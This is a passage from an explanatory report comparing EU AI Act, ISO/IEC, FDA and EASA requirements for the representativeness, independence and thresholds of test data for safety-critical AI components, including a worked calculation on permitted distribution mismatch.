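The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and entered into force in August 2024. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. A car maker that tests a detector intended for Sweden only on Spanish streets would have trouble meeting this requirement.

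Under Article 10, a company may achieve these qualities with a combination of datasets. A company that needs both each condition in its real-world proportion and enough rare cases can estimate the failure probability on a random sample of real use and keep a second dataset for rainy nights and other rare scenarios.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state this accuracy and how the company measured it. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people, whereas a single average could satisfy the wording of Article 15. Under Article 9, companies must test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. The law leaves the choice of thresholds to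 them.

In the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 10 and 15 apply directly to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. For aircraft and cars, the EU instead has to take the same requirements into account when it writes its aviation and vehicle rules, which is why EASA is drafting its own specifications.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) amended the Act and replaced the paragraph that separates these two groups of products, so manufacturers need to consult the amended text. The Council of the EU's draft of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also amended the EU's basic regulation on aviation safety. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the requirements for high-risk systems would apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety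 law, such as medical devices.

### International standards on data quality

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, published in 2024 and 2025, gives companies in any industry a common vocabulary, measures and management processes for data quality in machine learning. Part 2 treats balance, completeness and representativeness as separate characteristics, so a team can report that its dataset is well balanced but not representative. Each team decides which characteristic matters more for its own project, such as a pedestrian detector, and how high the scores have to be, because the series does not specify either.

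ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are also preparing ISO/IEC 22440, on the use of AI in safety functions such as an emergency stop. It was still in development in October 2026, so no company can yet claim to comply with it. In June, DIN (2026), Germany's national standards body, published DIN SPEC 92007, which sets general requirements for test datasets that serve as a reference.

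### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its detailed advice on AI as guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued in January 2025, describes what a manufacturer should submit for approval. The FDA recommends test data that represent the device's intended patients and are independent of the development data. It also recommends results with confidence intervals for subgroups, such as patients of different ages or sexes. A manufacturer can follow all of this advice and still miss a group that its records do not identify, such as the collapsed-lung patients without chest drains.

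The draft also asks manufacturers not to use the word "validation" for tuning, because in medical regulation the word means showing that the finished device meets its users' needs. Otherwise, a manufacturer that reports good "validation results" could mean results on data its developers used throughout the project.

A second FDA document, which became final in December 2024, concerns planned changes. Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain its fracture network every year on X-rays from new hospitals. It can submit a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

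1. a description of the changes it intends to make;
2. a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks and the steps it will take if a version fails;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release each version that passes without applying again. This is a practical way to handle new versions, which cannot rely on the old version's test results. It also makes the test data more important, because the FDA does not review each release beforehand. The protocol should therefore explain how the manufacturer will keep the test data away from its developers.

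Outsiders see only part of this evidence. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the public summaries of AI devices that the FDA has cleared, and proposes that each include a standard section on trustworthiness, where manufacturers would describe how they monitor performance after release, detect changes in the patient population and compare subgroups. A manufacturer may have given the FDA results that the public summary leaves out, but hospitals also need those results to judge whether a device will work for their own patients.

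### The requirements compared

The table covers published documents. ISO/IEC 5259 addresses the data rather than a component's performance, so it leaves two of its entries in the table for the project to decide.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Makeup of the data | Results per scenario or group | Independence of test data | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Complete and representative | All pairs of ODD parameters | No shared data points in safety-related uses | None; the company sets its own |
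| NPA 2025-07 | Draft rule | Representative of operating conditions | None mentioned in EASA's description | Independent datasets | None mentioned in EASA's description |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published specification, voluntary | Complete and representative | Depends on the component's safety requirements | Listed as a property of datasets | None |
| EU AI Act | Law in force; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Sufficiently representative and as complete as possible | For specific groups of people, where appropriate | Test data serve for an independent evaluation | None; the company sets its own in advance |
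| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Published standards, voluntary | Separate measures of balance, completeness and representativeness | Left to the project | Left to the project | None |
| FDA documents | Guidance: a draft of January 2025 and a final text of December 2024 | Representative of the intended patients | Recommended for subgroups | Separate from development data | None for devices in general |

Representativeness is the most common requirement among the documents in the table. None of them requires every scenario to have an equal share of the test data, and none allows a large training set to substitute for test evidence. EASA comes closest to requiring a result for every scenario, but it asks only for results for pairs of conditions and sets no pass mark.

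### Representativeness without a threshold

In its guidance, EASA asks for representative data but sets no limit on how far a dataset may depart from real use. The company chooses how to measure the mismatch, proposes a limit and explains why it is strict enough. EASA then judges the argument for each product.

Whether a dataset passes can depend on the measure chosen. The earlier dataset of 10,000 images, with 4 per cent rainy nights instead of 3 per cent, failed the chi-squared test but was an excellent match by Cramér's V on the scale that Stefani and colleagues propose. A company free to choose after seeing both results could report the better one. EASA advises companies to set requirements for the method before they select it, so that they do not justify a convenient choice afterwards.

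For images, EASA also describes a way to test the method itself. A program examines a dataset and estimates the probability that it comes from the intended conditions. The company has to show that this probability is high for datasets from those conditions and low for other datasets. The check takes little work because it needs no labels. The strength of the evidence depends on which unsuitable datasets the company tries. For example, a program that gives a low probability to desert roads when the intended conditions are Swedish may still give a high probability to a Swedish dataset with too few rainy nights.

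EASA leaves the limit open for several reasons, the first being that engineers seldom have reliable information about how conditions are distributed in use. EASA concluded from the MLEAP research project that companies have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement. The *MLEAP final deliverable* therefore gives companies a grid for choosing methods instead of prescribing a single test.

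Another reason is proportionality. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that assurance effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A program that suggests a radio frequency to a pilot, who then checks it, needs less evidence than one that guides a landing. EASA also expects its guidance to change with the technology and in-service experience, and a number fixed too early could be hard to remove.

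The critics accept most of this but object that it leaves companies without a method. According to Stefani and colleagues, the guidance does not specify how to quantify completeness and representativeness or which measures are adequate when an ODD has many parameters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes a similar gap, the lack of regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. A company may therefore spend a year collecting data before learning that EASA does not accept its measure.

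The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators should certify AI systems to the same standards as other civil aviation systems, and that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of control. Flexible requirements are harder to defend if they allow two companies with similar products to supply very different amounts of evidence.

Stefani and colleagues suggest an order of work to fill part of the gap. A team first compares the data with the expected distribution and adds data where there is too little. It checks the combinations of parameters only after that, because new data would change the result of an earlier check. But filling in missing combinations also changes the distribution, so the team has to return to the first step or correct the distribution by weighting.

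A single limit for all components would be hard to justify, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the maker of detector A may accept a failure probability of up to 2.5 per cent. The estimate is 2.2 per cent, which leaves 0.3 percentage points for error. The error from a mismatch is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the detector's highest and lowest miss rates, which is 19 points for A, so the distance may be at most

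0.3 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.016

Now take another detector with the same average, whose miss rates all lie between 1.5 and 3.5 per cent. The gap is 2 points, and the permitted distance is 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15, nearly ten times as large. A common limit of 0.15 would be much too loose for A, and one of 0.016 would force the other company to match real use far more closely than safety requires. (Both figures leave out the random error of the test, which would reduce them.)

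The calculation supports EASA's decision not to fix a number, but also the critics, because a regulator could prescribe the formula and let each company insert its own figures. The company would agree the permitted error with EASA before the test and add the miss rates afterwards. EASA's process already allows for this, because the DM-08 check of the datasets ends only after the company has tested the finished component.
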